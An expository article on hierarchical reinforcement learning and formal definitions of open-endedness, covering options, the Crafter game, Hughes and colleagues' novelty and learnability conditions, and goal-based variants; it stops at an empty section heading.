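# Open-endedness as a setting for hierarchical reinforcement learning

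## Hierarchical reinforcement learning and the case for open-ended settings

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In the plain version, the agent picks one small action at a time. Hierarchical reinforcement learning also gives it skills, which are stretches of behaviour lasting several steps, and lets it choose a whole skill as a single decision. The idea goes back at least to the early 1990s, but a persistent difficulty is that finding good skills can take more experience and computation than solving the task without them. Researchers therefore need to know which settings are likely to justify the effort. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, argues that open-ended systems are particularly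 promising because they keep presenting new goals that a learner may be able to reach.

### States, actions and rewards

A small video game contains all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Each round takes place on a new random map of 64 by 64 cells, where the player gathers materials, builds tools, finds food and water, and fends off monsters. At every time step the game is in some *state*: where the player stands, what lies around, what the player carries, how hungry the player is. The agent picks one of 17 *actions*, such as moving left or placing a table. The game then passes to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is a single number. Crafter pays +1 the first time in a round that the agent unlocks one of 22 achievements, such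 as collecting wood or making a stone sword. It also takes away 0.1 for each health point lost and gives 0.1 for each one regained. Most steps pay nothing. (Strictly, the agent sees only an image of the nearby cells, so it has to remember the rest.)

A *policy* is a rule that assigns, in each state, a probability to each action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

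G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the hundredth step adds about 0.37 to the return, and one on the thousandth adds about 0.00004. Many algorithms estimate an action value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

So far, the reward has given the agent a single goal. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the current goal as input alongside the state, so one network can direct the agent to a tree when the goal is wood and to a lake when the goal is water. Each goal has its own reward function, which rewards the agent for reaching it.

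### Options and the high-level policy

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) formally defined skills as *options*, which became the most widely used definition. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy that selects actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of the option ending in each state. In their example of opening a door, the option may start wherever there is a door, the policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and the option ends once the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can mix skills and single actions.

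Making a pickaxe in Crafter shows how options fit together. The player needs wood to place a table, and must then stand near the table with wood in hand to make the tool. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a suite of research tools for the game, lists the price of a wood pickaxe as one piece of wood. Three options would cover the job:

| Option | May start when | What its policy does | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
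| Collect wood | a tree is in view | walks to the tree and harvests it | the agent carries enough wood |
| Make a table | the agent carries enough wood | finds open ground and places the table | a table stands nearby |
| Make a pickaxe | the agent carries wood and a table is in view | walks to the table and crafts | the agent carries a pickaxe |

Given the current state, the *high-level policy* selects an option that can start there. The option's own policy then controls the agent until the option ends, and the high-level policy selects again.

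Suppose the nearest tree is 12 steps away and the agent must collect five pieces of wood. A *flat agent*, one without options, makes 12 moves, harvests five times, places the table and crafts the pickaxe. It makes 19 decisions with 17 choices at each, which gives more than 10²³ possible sequences. An agent that can also choose the three options needs only three decisions with 20 choices at each, which gives 8,000 sequences. This comparison overstates the advantage of the hierarchy, since many of the long sequences also end in a pickaxe and somebody has to supply the options, but the sequence of decisions is still much shorter.

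Learning at the upper level works much as it does at the lower. Say that option o starts in state s, runs for k steps, collects a discounted reward r on the way and ends in state s′. The agent then corrects its estimate of the option's value in one update, where α is a small step size:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

The maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. The factor γᵏ keeps the discount dependent on elapsed time. Options reduce the number of decisions between the start and a distant reward, but not the time between them.

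Sutton and colleagues showed the effect on planning in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They supplied two options per room, each leading to one of the room's exits, and computed the value of every cell in repeated sweeps over the grid. With single-step actions, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep. With the hallway options, accurate values filled the rooms next to the goal after one sweep and the whole grid after two. Sutton and colleagues noted that this case was favourable because the goal was itself a hallway, where some of the options end. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not fully solve the task, so the planner needed single-step actions as well. They also warned that adding options indiscriminately can slow planning.

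Current systems implement the high-level policy in different ways. The agent in *HERAKLES* (2025) plays Crafter with a high-level policy that recombines a growing set of low-level skills. In *CODE-SHARP* (2026), the high-level policy is a program. A language model receives existing skills for Craftax, a harder extension of Crafter, and writes a list of conditions, each paired with the skill that achieves it. The agent works through the list in order.

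### What hierarchy should make easier

Klissarov and colleagues group the expected benefits by the problem each one eases. The first is exploration, since an agent that commits to a skill travels further than one that chooses again at every step, and can search among whole behaviours. Credit assignment, which means working out which earlier decision led to a late reward, gets easier when there are fewer decisions to consider. Skills learned for one task can also transfer to another. In *CrafterDojo*'s recipes, all six of Crafter's pickaxes and swords require wood, so an agent that can collect wood already has one of the skills needed to make each of them. In planning, a model that predicts where a whole skill will end covers many steps in one prediction, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. Klissarov and colleagues also mention interpretability, because people can understand "reach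 the stairs" more easily than a list of forces at a robot's joints.

All of this assumes that the agent already has good options. *Option discovery* is the problem of constructing them from experience, data or a foundation model (a large model pretrained on broad data) when nobody has written them by hand. It involves deciding what an option should achieve and then learning to achieve it. For a robot, a discovery method might choose holding an object as a useful subgoal, define a reward for it, and train a policy to earn that reward. It would also learn which positions a grasp can start from and when the grasp has succeeded. Discovery uses resources, so it is worthwhile only if the options later save at least as much as it used.

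Discovered skills can also be combined into new ones. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) describes a robot that must occasionally move an apple from one box to another. It starts with five motor skills. A discovery algorithm detects that the pre-grasp always comes before the grasp and merges the two into one skill for grabbing the apple. After another round, the problem has a single skill, moving the apple to the other box, and it no longer includes the robot's joints and motors, only whether the apple is in box one and whether it is in box two.

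The merging is useful because the errand recurs. Konidaris measures a hierarchy by the average time an agent takes to solve many problems drawn from the same world. A hierarchy makes some of these problems easier and others harder. The worst case is a problem that can be solved only at the lowest level, because the planner may first search every higher level without finding a solution. Whether a hierarchy is worth having therefore depends on which problems the agent will face.

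### The claim about open-ended systems

Klissarov and colleagues make a similar argument, using the example of a programmer with unlimited time and only one task to solve. That programmer's best choice might be assembly language, which controls the hardware directly. Working programmers use high-level languages and libraries, and accept slower programs, because they have many programs to write and often need the same pieces. These pieces are useful because of their *modularity*, which lets programmers reuse the solution to a subtask without caring how it works inside, and their *compositionality*, which lets them recombine such solutions to solve a wider range of harder problems.

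They therefore argue that "task complexity alone is not a sufficient justification" for hierarchy. This goes against the common habit of trying hierarchical methods when ordinary ones fail on a hard problem. They warn that for a single narrow task, the overhead of learning a hierarchy will probably cancel much of the advantage, and that hierarchy may bring no gain in a complex environment without identifiable, repeated structure. Hierarchy suits a long-horizon environment with many different goals whose solutions overlap, whether the environment or the agent sets the goals.

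Klissarov and colleagues take their notion of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues, whose paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines it by how novel and learnable a system's output is to an observer. Klissarov and colleagues restate it as "a constant flow of novel and possibly learnable goals" and add that such goals commonly share some underlying structure. The definition doesn't include this overlap between goals, which is the property that makes skills reusable. They offer it as an observation about open-ended systems in general, without a proof or a measurement.

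Their examples are illustrations, and they fit the description unevenly. Minecraft probably fits best. Its recipes build on one another, so that diamond tools need a chain of earlier crafting steps, and wood from a tree can go into a shelter against the monsters that come at night. Web agents are programs that carry out tasks on websites. The sites and user preferences keep changing, while many of the tasks have a lot in common. The case for robotics rests on long horizons and on recombining skills. A robot that can reach, orient its gripper and apply the right force could use those skills on many objects. But a robot that does one job on one production line seems to fall under the warning about narrow tasks. NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, requires both quick tactics and long-term strategy in a great variety of situations, but it has a fixed ending, in which the player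 retrieves an amulet and ascends. Calling such a game open-ended uses the word in a looser sense than Hughes and colleagues do, though the word has been used that way before.

### Where the term comes from

The word "open-ended" came into computing from the study of evolution. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019), researchers in artificial life, who try to reproduce lifelike processes in software and other media, made nature's inventiveness a central subject and called it open-ended evolution. *Creativity in Evolution* reports that some of them stressed one mechanism: organisms form part of one another's surroundings, so when one adapts, conditions change for the others, and they must adapt in turn.

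In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) recount attempts to run such a process on a computer. Artificial worlds such as Tierra and Avida held populations of evolving programs, and their builders hoped for an explosion of complexity. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed a set of measurements, called activity statistics, to gauge how open-ended such a world was. A world named Geb passed this test at its highest level, but Stanley and colleagues write that anyone watching could see creatures learn to chase each other and little else of interest.

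A later algorithm, novelty search, separated open-endedness from miniature ecosystems. It has no target and selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. Starting from simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced robots that walked better, on average, than those from a search that selected for walking. Researchers could then pursue open-endedness with search algorithms in almost any domain, including machine learning.

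Reinforcement learning researchers came to use "open-ended" more loosely. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) describes open-ended learning as a broad category of problems and algorithms concerned with learning "in a perpetual and unguided manner". It includes Crafter, NetHack and Minecraft among the benchmarks, for features such as procedurally generated worlds and the reuse of skills. Crafter, though, has only 22 achievements. Matthews and colleagues rewrote it to run about 250 times faster and trained a flat agent for a billion steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The agent averaged about 90% of the maximum reward, which shows that an environment can have all these features and still leave an agent little more to achieve.

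So the claim needs the stricter sense of the word, and even then several questions remain. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness for the things a system produces, but a learner needs goals, and new things may not bring new goals. Even if new goals keep coming, they may not have enough in common for old skills to have been worth learning. It is also unclear whether hierarchical agents outperform flat ones in the settings where the argument favours them, where an endless flow of goals would come from, and whether a learner can keep adding skills without the collection becoming a burden. Finally, researchers would need a way to tell whether a learner that has improved for a year is open-ended or has just not reached its limit yet.

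## Hughes et al.'s definition: novelty, learnability and the observer

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes et al. define open-endedness by how well an *observer* can predict a *system*'s later outputs from its earlier ones. The system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, such as aircraft designs, game-playing policies or scientific papers, which the observer sees one by one. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if the sequence is both novel and learnable. Hughes et al. credit the intuition to Lisa Soros, an artificial life researcher, who said that an open-ended system surprises people "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

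### The two conditions

After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer has a statistical model that can predict any later artifact T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad that prediction is. Because the system's output may be partly random, the conditions use the expected loss E[ℓ(t, T)], roughly the average loss over many identical copies of the system.

The sequence is *novel* if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

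If the observer's model is frozen at any time t, then for every artifact T that comes after t, there is a later artifact T′ that the frozen model predicts worse than it predicts T.

The sequence is *learnable* if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

For any artifact T and any two moments before it, the observer predicts T better from the later moment, when it has seen more of the history.

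The losses in this table satisfy both conditions, provided that every further column is 3 higher than the one before it:

| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 2 | Artifact 3 | Artifact 4 | Artifact 5 | Artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | – | – | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 7 |

Each row shows the losses of one frozen model. Artifact 4 is easier than artifact 3, which novelty allows because artifact 5 is harder than both. In effect, novelty means that no row has a largest entry. Learnability requires the loss in each column to fall with every extra artifact seen.

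The lowest entry in each column is the loss on the next artifact. Here these losses are 3, 5, 3, 5, 7 and keep rising, so the observer gets worse at predicting the next artifact even though every artifact helps. The sequence is still learnable, because learnability requires only that history be useful.

### The loss function decides what is interesting

Hughes and colleagues use the loss function to account for whether an artifact is interesting, so neither formula has a separate term for it. The loss function determines what the observer is trying to predict. For example, a research student will study a paper's new method closely and ignore its font, so the student's loss includes mistakes about the method but not about the font.

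The observer must fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system, and the loss must treat artifacts and predictions alike. Otherwise an observer could ignore what the system produced, make up a novel and learnable sequence, and credit the system with it. For example, an observer could judge a stack of papers by inventing a line of research without reading them.

This rule prevents cheating but still allows many different losses. Suppose the artifacts are successive versions of an agent that is learning to play Crafter. An observer who predicts which of the 22 achievements each version can unlock will stop being surprised once the agent unlocks them all. Another observer, who predicts the agent's exact route across each map, might stay surprised for much longer. Even if both fix their loss beforehand, they may disagree about whether the agent is open-ended.

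### Televisions, papers and Go

A television showing random static is the usual example of something unpredictable and dull. Static is learnable for a while, because the observer can learn that every pixel is equally likely to take any value. Hughes et al. write that static loses its novelty once the observer's model has converged. Under their formula, however, static is never novel. Its statistics don't change over time, so a frozen model has the same expected loss on every future frame.

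If someone keeps switching the television to new channels, each with its own arbitrary distribution, every switch may bring something new, but learnability fails because the old channels carry no information about the next one. Novelty may also fail. If the channels are drawn from a fixed distribution, a frozen model has the same expected loss on every channel from the next switch onward, so its expected loss stops rising. Novelty would require channels that get harder to predict over time.

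Hughes et al.'s example of an open-ended system is a research laboratory. Its artifacts are its papers, and the observer is a student at another laboratory. A student who knows Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and current particle physics harder still. Reading the earlier work helps the student understand the later work, which is partly why papers cite earlier papers.

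Someone who reads Wikipedia from simple articles to difficult ones has a similar experience until they forget too much of what they have read. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, and having read more articles then stops helping. In a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, novelty ends before forgetting becomes the limit, because the reader has understood every article.

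The observer matters just as much as the system. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft, watched by a mouse, a student of aerospace engineering and a superintelligent alien. The mouse can't predict the designs and never learns to. The student finds them surprising and can work out the principles behind them. The alien already knows so much about flight that no design is new. The system is open-ended only for the student. (Read strictly, the alien's case fails learnability as well, since a loss that is already as low as possible can't fall.)

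Their main real example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which improved by playing against itself. The artifacts are the policies it went through in training. Expert players consider some of its winning moves very unlikely. People who study its play get better, and further training produces policies that beat them again. At some point the policies become too strange for an average player to learn from. They are never novel to an oracle who knows the perfect strategy and predicts each policy's win rate against it. Self-play has not covered the whole game, since other researchers searched for weaknesses in programs built like AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero and found strategies that beat them and are simple enough for amateurs to copy.

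The evidence that AlphaGo is open-ended is suggestive. People improve at Go, which shows that they learn something from its policies, but this is evidence about winning games, while the formulas are about predicting policies. A win rate also can't exceed 1, so an observer who tracks win rates can find AlphaGo novel forever only if the surprises keep getting smaller.

### A random walk passes

Some sequences satisfy both conditions without seeming open-ended at all. Hughes and colleagues don't discuss the following case. Let each artifact be a number equal to the previous one plus a random step, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The best prediction of any later number is the last one seen, and its expected squared error is

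E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

For a frozen model, the error grows without limit as T increases, so the walk is novel. Seeing more of the walk brings the observer closer to T and reduces the error, so the walk is also learnable. But the observer may have known the rule from the start and learned only the walk's latest position.

Hughes et al. address a related problem, which is that in practice one can only estimate an expectation. They propose subtracting from the loss an estimate of the irreducible noise, the part of the error that no observer could avoid. Whether this excludes the random walk depends on what counts as irreducible. An observer who has seen t steps can't get the error below T − t, even knowing the rule. Treating all of that error as noise leaves zero everywhere, so the walk fails both conditions, as it should. But subtracting only the noise in the step that produces artifact T leaves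 T − t − 1, and the walk still meets both conditions.

Even the more thorough subtraction fails once the walk has a slight drift, a constant amount added at every step, which the observer has to estimate from the average step so far. The expected squared error is then

E[ℓ(t, T)] = (T − t) + (T − t)²/t

Subtracting the unavoidable error, T − t, leaves (T − t)²/t. After 10 steps, this is 10 for artifact 20 and 1,000 for artifact 110. After 100 steps, it is 1 for artifact 110. The remaining error rises with T, because a small mistake about the drift causes a larger error the further ahead the observer predicts, and it falls with t. The sequence is therefore novel and learnable forever, although the drift is the only number to learn.

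*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides the information in data into a structured part, called epiplexity, and a random part, for an observer with a given amount of computing time. The division changes with the computing time. For example, an encrypted message is noise to a reader without the time to break the code. An estimate of how much noise to subtract would therefore depend on the observer.

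### Novelty that fades towards nothing

Hughes and colleagues don't require the loss to rise by any particular amount. Suppose an observer who has seen t artifacts has a loss of ℓ(t, T) = 1 − t/T on artifact T. After seeing 10 artifacts, the observer has a loss of 0.5 on artifact 20, 0.9 on artifact 100, 0.99 on artifact 1,000 and 0.999 on artifact 10,000. The loss rises towards 1 as T grows and falls as t grows, so the sequence meets the conditions for both novelty and learnability. Yet for an observer who has seen only 10 artifacts, the loss rises by less than 0.01 in total after artifact 1,000.

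Requiring the loss to rise without limit would rule out every loss with a maximum, including error rates and win rates. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, instead measure how much an agent needs to know. They also object to the 2024 definition because, they argue, an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without acquiring information that improves its performance.

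Their theory covers *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward in a situation that never changes. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level is the least information about the unknown environment that an agent needs to choose an action with that expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow at least in proportion to time. A bandit with a fixed, finite list of actions is not open-ended, because naming one of 17 actions, for example, never takes more than about 4 bits. In bandits where reward depends linearly on finitely many unknown numbers, with ordinary Gaussian noise, information grows only like the logarithm of time, as it does in the drifting walk, which is too slow to qualify.

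They then construct a bandit that meets the definition. It works like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value that averages −1 and has a standard deviation of 1. The agent may turn on any finite set of switches, and receives the sum of their values plus noise. Only about one switch in six has a positive value, so the agent has to keep finding out which ones are good. An agent that considers only the first M switches eventually stops learning, while one that extends its range at a suitable pace keeps learning at a steady rate. In a variant, the reward is always 0 or 1, and the sum of the values affects only the probability of getting a 1. This variant is also open-ended, because each step closer to a perfect score requires knowing about more switches.

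So a limit on the score doesn't necessarily limit how much there is to learn. This test is better than asking whether losses rise, but so far it applies only to bandits. It doesn't yet cover agents whose actions change the state of the world, and only those agents have any use for skills that last several steps.

### Horizons and other versions

Because no observer can watch forever, Hughes and colleagues call a system *finitely* open-ended with horizon τ if it is open-ended for t and T below τ, and *infinitely* open-ended if this holds however large τ is. They estimate a horizon of about a month of training for AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated world of many tasks.

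Hughes et al. don't specify whether the later artifact T′ must also come before the horizon. If it must, no system can qualify, because a finite sequence of losses always has a maximum, which no later loss exceeds. If T′ may come after the horizon, the definition works, but whether a system qualifies depends on an artifact the observer will never see. Experiments would need a weaker condition, perhaps that new record losses keep occurring until shortly before the horizon.

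Learnability is demanding in a different way, since every artifact must help with every later one. A laboratory that publishes a single irrelevant paper fails. Hughes and colleagues recognise that the condition is strict and propose a version that they describe as weaker and more practical:

P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ

Here the chance that extra history fails to reduce the loss must stay below a small number δ. This condition is not always weaker than the original. An irrelevant paper leaves the loss unchanged, which counts as a failure to reduce it. The random walk, which met the original condition, fails this one. If the steps follow a bell curve and artifact T is 100 steps away, seeing one more step makes the prediction worse about 48% of the time. Many observers that do learn would fail for the same reason, because one more example helps them only slightly and on average. Hughes and colleagues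 leave open whether δ should vary with t, t′ and T. It probably should, so that a long stretch of extra history has to help more reliably than a single artifact.

Hughes and colleagues also restate the definition in terms of compression. The observer uses the history to encode each artifact as a string of bits. A sequence is novel if, for a fixed history, every artifact is eventually followed by one that needs a longer string, and learnable if a longer history always shortens the string for a given later artifact. They conjecture that this is equivalent to the original definition under suitable conditions. Those conditions would have to be quite restrictive, because strings have whole numbers of bits. If some later string is always longer, the lengths must grow without limit, which excludes fading novelty. Each artifact seen must also save at least one bit on every later artifact, so an observer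 who has seen only one artifact must need at least 998 bits to encode the artifact in position 1,000. The code may discard detail up to a set tolerance, and a broader version of the definition compares code lengths across all tolerances at once.

### Whether the observer makes it subjective

Hughes and colleagues argue that a claim about whether a system is open-ended becomes objective once one names the observer. For example, experiments on human predictions can address whether a system is open-ended for human experts. Their argument responds to a worry, raised earlier by researchers in artificial life, that such claims cannot be objective because observers can disagree, as a mouse, a student and an alien can about the same aircraft designs.

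Hughes et al. also argue that reasonable observers would eventually agree about which systems are open-ended, if "reasonable" means that their predictions eventually come close to those of Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation and gives more weight to simpler ones.

A claim about what a given person can predict is factual, so the first reply seems right to me in substance, or at least no worse than the way statistics treats a forecast.

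The argument that observers will eventually agree is weaker. Solomonoff induction needs unlimited computation, so observers who come close to it resemble the alien, but the definition is most useful for observers with limited memory and time. Even if observers agreed perfectly about predictions, they could still choose different losses.

### Earlier definitions from artificial life

Artificial life researchers had mostly defined open-endedness by what a system does, without an explicit observer. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) sort the older definitions into four families: perpetual novelty, evolution without bound, continual growth of complexity, and open-endedness as the essence of life. They conclude that continual novelty is necessary for open-endedness but not sufficient, while continual growth of complexity is sufficient but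 not necessary.

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, looked for the causes of open-endedness and proposed four conditions that any evolving world would have to meet. Hughes and colleagues match each one to a part of their own definition:

| Condition | Reason for it | Counterpart in the 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they reproduce | Stops the population from declining into trivial behaviour | Learnability |
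| New individuals create new ways of meeting the criterion | No human designer could write an endless ladder of tasks | Novelty |
| Individuals decide how and where they interact with the world | No designer could foresee the best opportunity for each one | The observer cannot intervene |
| The size and complexity of individuals have no limit in principle | Complexity needs room to grow | Novelty |

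Giraffes illustrate the second row, since they could not have evolved before trees. To test the conditions, Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures that can reproduce only after settling in a place that matches their colours. Settled creatures become part of the scenery, which gives later creatures new places to match. When the researchers removed one of the four conditions, evolution stagnated. They left open whether the four together are sufficient.

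The conditions only loosely match the 2024 definition. A minimal criterion keeps creatures from becoming trivial, but it doesn't ensure that past creatures help predict future ones. A creature's freedom to choose where it goes is also quite different from an observer's inability to interfere. The conditions are more useful as a guide to building an open-ended system, which the 2024 formulas don't provide.

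Banzhaf and colleagues instead classify novelty relative to a scientist's model of the system. *Variation* changes a value already in the model, such as the size of a finch's beak. *Innovation* adds something to the model, such as a new species. *Emergence* requires new concepts for building models, as when single cells first form an organism, which is a new level of organisation. Only innovation and emergence count as open-ended events, and an open-ended system can keep producing them.

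This deals with the random walk, because however far the number wanders, it is still the same variable with a new value. But what counts as an innovation now depends on the scientist's model, just as the 2024 definition depends on the loss. If the model already includes a species, the arrival of that species is not an innovation.

Banzhaf and colleagues also doubt that any finite system can go on forever. If each unit is made of ten parts from the level below, a unit six levels up needs a million basic parts, and a computer soon runs out of memory. They therefore distinguish *theoretically* open-ended systems from *effectively* open-ended ones, which can still produce more open-ended events. The second definition avoids the problem with T′ because it depends on what is still possible at a given time, not on what happens at the end of the sequence.

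Stepney and Beslon think that a fixed program probably can't keep producing open-ended events. In *Open-Endedness: Definitions and Shortcuts* (2016), they discuss the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Moving shapes called gliders appear that aren't defined in the rules, so an observer has to expand their model to include them. But the program can't build on gliders, because its code has no way of recognising them.

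### Foundation models and the 722 manuscripts

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues argued that the foundation models of the time were not open-ended, for much the same reason as the television showing static. Developers typically train such a model on a fixed dataset. Since the model could learn the distribution of that data, an observer can learn it too, and the model's output will eventually stop being novel to that observer. They restricted the claim to observers who can model the training data, and conceded that people might be surprised for a long time because human memory is limited. They also allowed that developers might overcome this limit, for example by retraining the model on new data, or by prompting it to recombine ideas and checking the results against an external measure of validity.

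The restriction matters because no human can model the training data of a large language model, yet Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers. An observer can also have data without knowing what follows from it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives the example of factoring a large number, which determines its factors even though finding them can take enormous computation. On that account, a learner with a fixed dataset can still be *computationally* open-ended, by searching further into what it already has, but it cannot be *empirically* open, which means acquiring new measurements and verified outcomes.

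Computation alone should go further in mathematics than in any other subject, and a large test of this came in October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted work by an internal model on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. Solutions to problems that mathematicians had not managed to solve are novel to them in the ordinary sense. An observer who knew only what AI could do in 2024 would have predicted these solutions badly.

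There is also some evidence of learnability. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because one contained a sign error, which invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. When results depend on one another in this way, reading one helps with the next. Whether people can keep up is less certain. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", and the manuscripts are learnable for human observers only as far as people manage to understand them.

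The release still does not show that the model is open-ended, because it was one batch and both conditions apply to a sequence that continues. It may not contradict the 2024 argument, which concerns training on fixed data. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts supply new data. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with models that have added memory somewhere between.

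The problems also came from people, who chose all of them before the model began. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI mostly used a single prompt for each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and published solutions or progress on about 9%. If the system includes the mathematicians who pose new problems and the developers who retrain the model, it may well be open-ended, but human mathematics was arguably open-ended already. To be open-ended on its own, the model would need a continuing supply of problems.

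## From artifacts to goals: what the learner must find novel, learnable and related

Klissarov and colleagues replace the artifacts in Hughes and colleagues' definition with goals, which a learner has to achieve rather than only predict as an observer would. The goals must be new to the learner and within its reach, rather than new to an outside observer and within that observer's reach. A sequence of artifacts can therefore meet the original definition and still be useless for acquiring skills.

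### Predicting a goal and mastering it

Suppose a wheeled robot receives the goal of travelling at 1 metre per second, then 2, then 3, and so on. An observer will soon spot the pattern and predict every later goal. But if the robot's top speed is 2.5 metres per second, no amount of practice will take it past the second goal. By contrast, when a robot has to catch balls thrown from random directions, nobody can predict where the next ball will come from, but the robot may learn to catch nearly all of them.

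The learner can also be the observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* allows a system to observe itself and gives AlphaGo as the example. AlphaGo's search finds better moves than its current policy would choose, and training on those moves improves the policy. Hughes and colleagues call an observer inside the system a *proxy observer* when its feedback improves the system.

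Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, turn a similar idea into a quantity that an agent can maximise, which they call *interactivity*:

I = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here "past" and "future" are stretches of the agent's own observations and actions. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that does so given y as input. An agent that repeats one action scores low, because a short program can produce its future even without its past. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires complicated behaviour that past experience makes predictable, a balance that Lewandowski and colleagues compare to novelty and learnability. No program can compute K in general,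 so their algorithm instead takes the prediction errors of a predictor frozen at the present moment and subtracts those of one that keeps learning.

One test of this idea used agents that observe only their own actions. An agent with a deep linear network learned to output a slowly changing wave. A simple predictor could follow the wave for a short time when the predictor was frozen, and for much longer when it kept learning. Agents with ordinary nonlinear networks could not sustain this, and their actions had no predictable pattern. The wave gives the predictor something to learn indefinitely, but the agent has not mastered anything most people would call a goal.

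One way to adapt the definition to mastery is to replace the observer's loss with the amount of practice a learner needs. Let N(t, T) be the number of attempts it takes to reach, say, 90% success on goal T after training on the first t goals. Novelty then means that for a learner frozen at any stage, every goal has a later one that would take more practice. Learnability means that training on each additional goal reduces the practice needed for later goals. For example, N for placing a table might fall from 500 for a beginner to 100 for a learner that can collect wood. For the robot with the limited top speed, N is infinite from the third goal onward, regardless of earlier training.

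This version is stricter than that of Klissarov and colleagues, who say only that the goals are "possibly learnable". It also implies some overlap between goals, because learning earlier goals can reduce the practice needed for later ones only if they have something in common. But the overlap may not be a skill. A learner whose vision improves will also need less practice on later goals, even if it has no options.

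### Goals from an open-ended process

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines open-endedness in a way that deals with goals directly. It starts with a *process*, which is anything that generates tokens over time. Tokens can be observations, reward functions, goals or whole problems. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, the process will later generate a token that is new to that observer. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct tokens, because there is always another new one to come.

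They then apply this to goal-conditioned problems, in which the reward depends on the current goal. Such a problem is open-ended if its goals come from an open-ended process.

This definition does not require learnability, so an observer who counts every frame of television static as new would have to call the static open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues say the main limitation is that the definition does not require the agent to improve at anything. They kept it minimal because earlier accounts had combined open-endedness with autonomy, intrinsic motivation and abstraction, which made it hard to see what was specific to open-endedness.

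A minimal definition of open-endedness includes trivial cases, and Sigaud and colleagues give two examples. In one, the goal is to count from 1 to N, and N keeps growing. In the other, the agent must travel at ever higher speeds that approach its top speed without reaching it. Both are open-ended for an observer who accepts any new number as a new goal.

The counting case also challenges their inference that an agent with an open-ended supply of goals must keep learning to remain optimal. A short program can count to any N it receives, so once the agent has learned that program, new numbers give it nothing more to learn. A goal can therefore be new to an observer without requiring anything new from the learner.

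Sigaud and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is for the observer to accept only goals that are substantially or interestingly new. The other is to draw goals from new spaces. In a *first-order* problem, all goals belong to one space, such as the possible positions of a robot's hand. In a *second-order* problem, one open-ended process generates new goal spaces and another generates goals within each of them. The robot might move on from positions of its hand to positions of a cup, and then to ways of laying a table. They acknowledge that the sequence of spaces could be trivial too.

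### Goals that learners set for themselves

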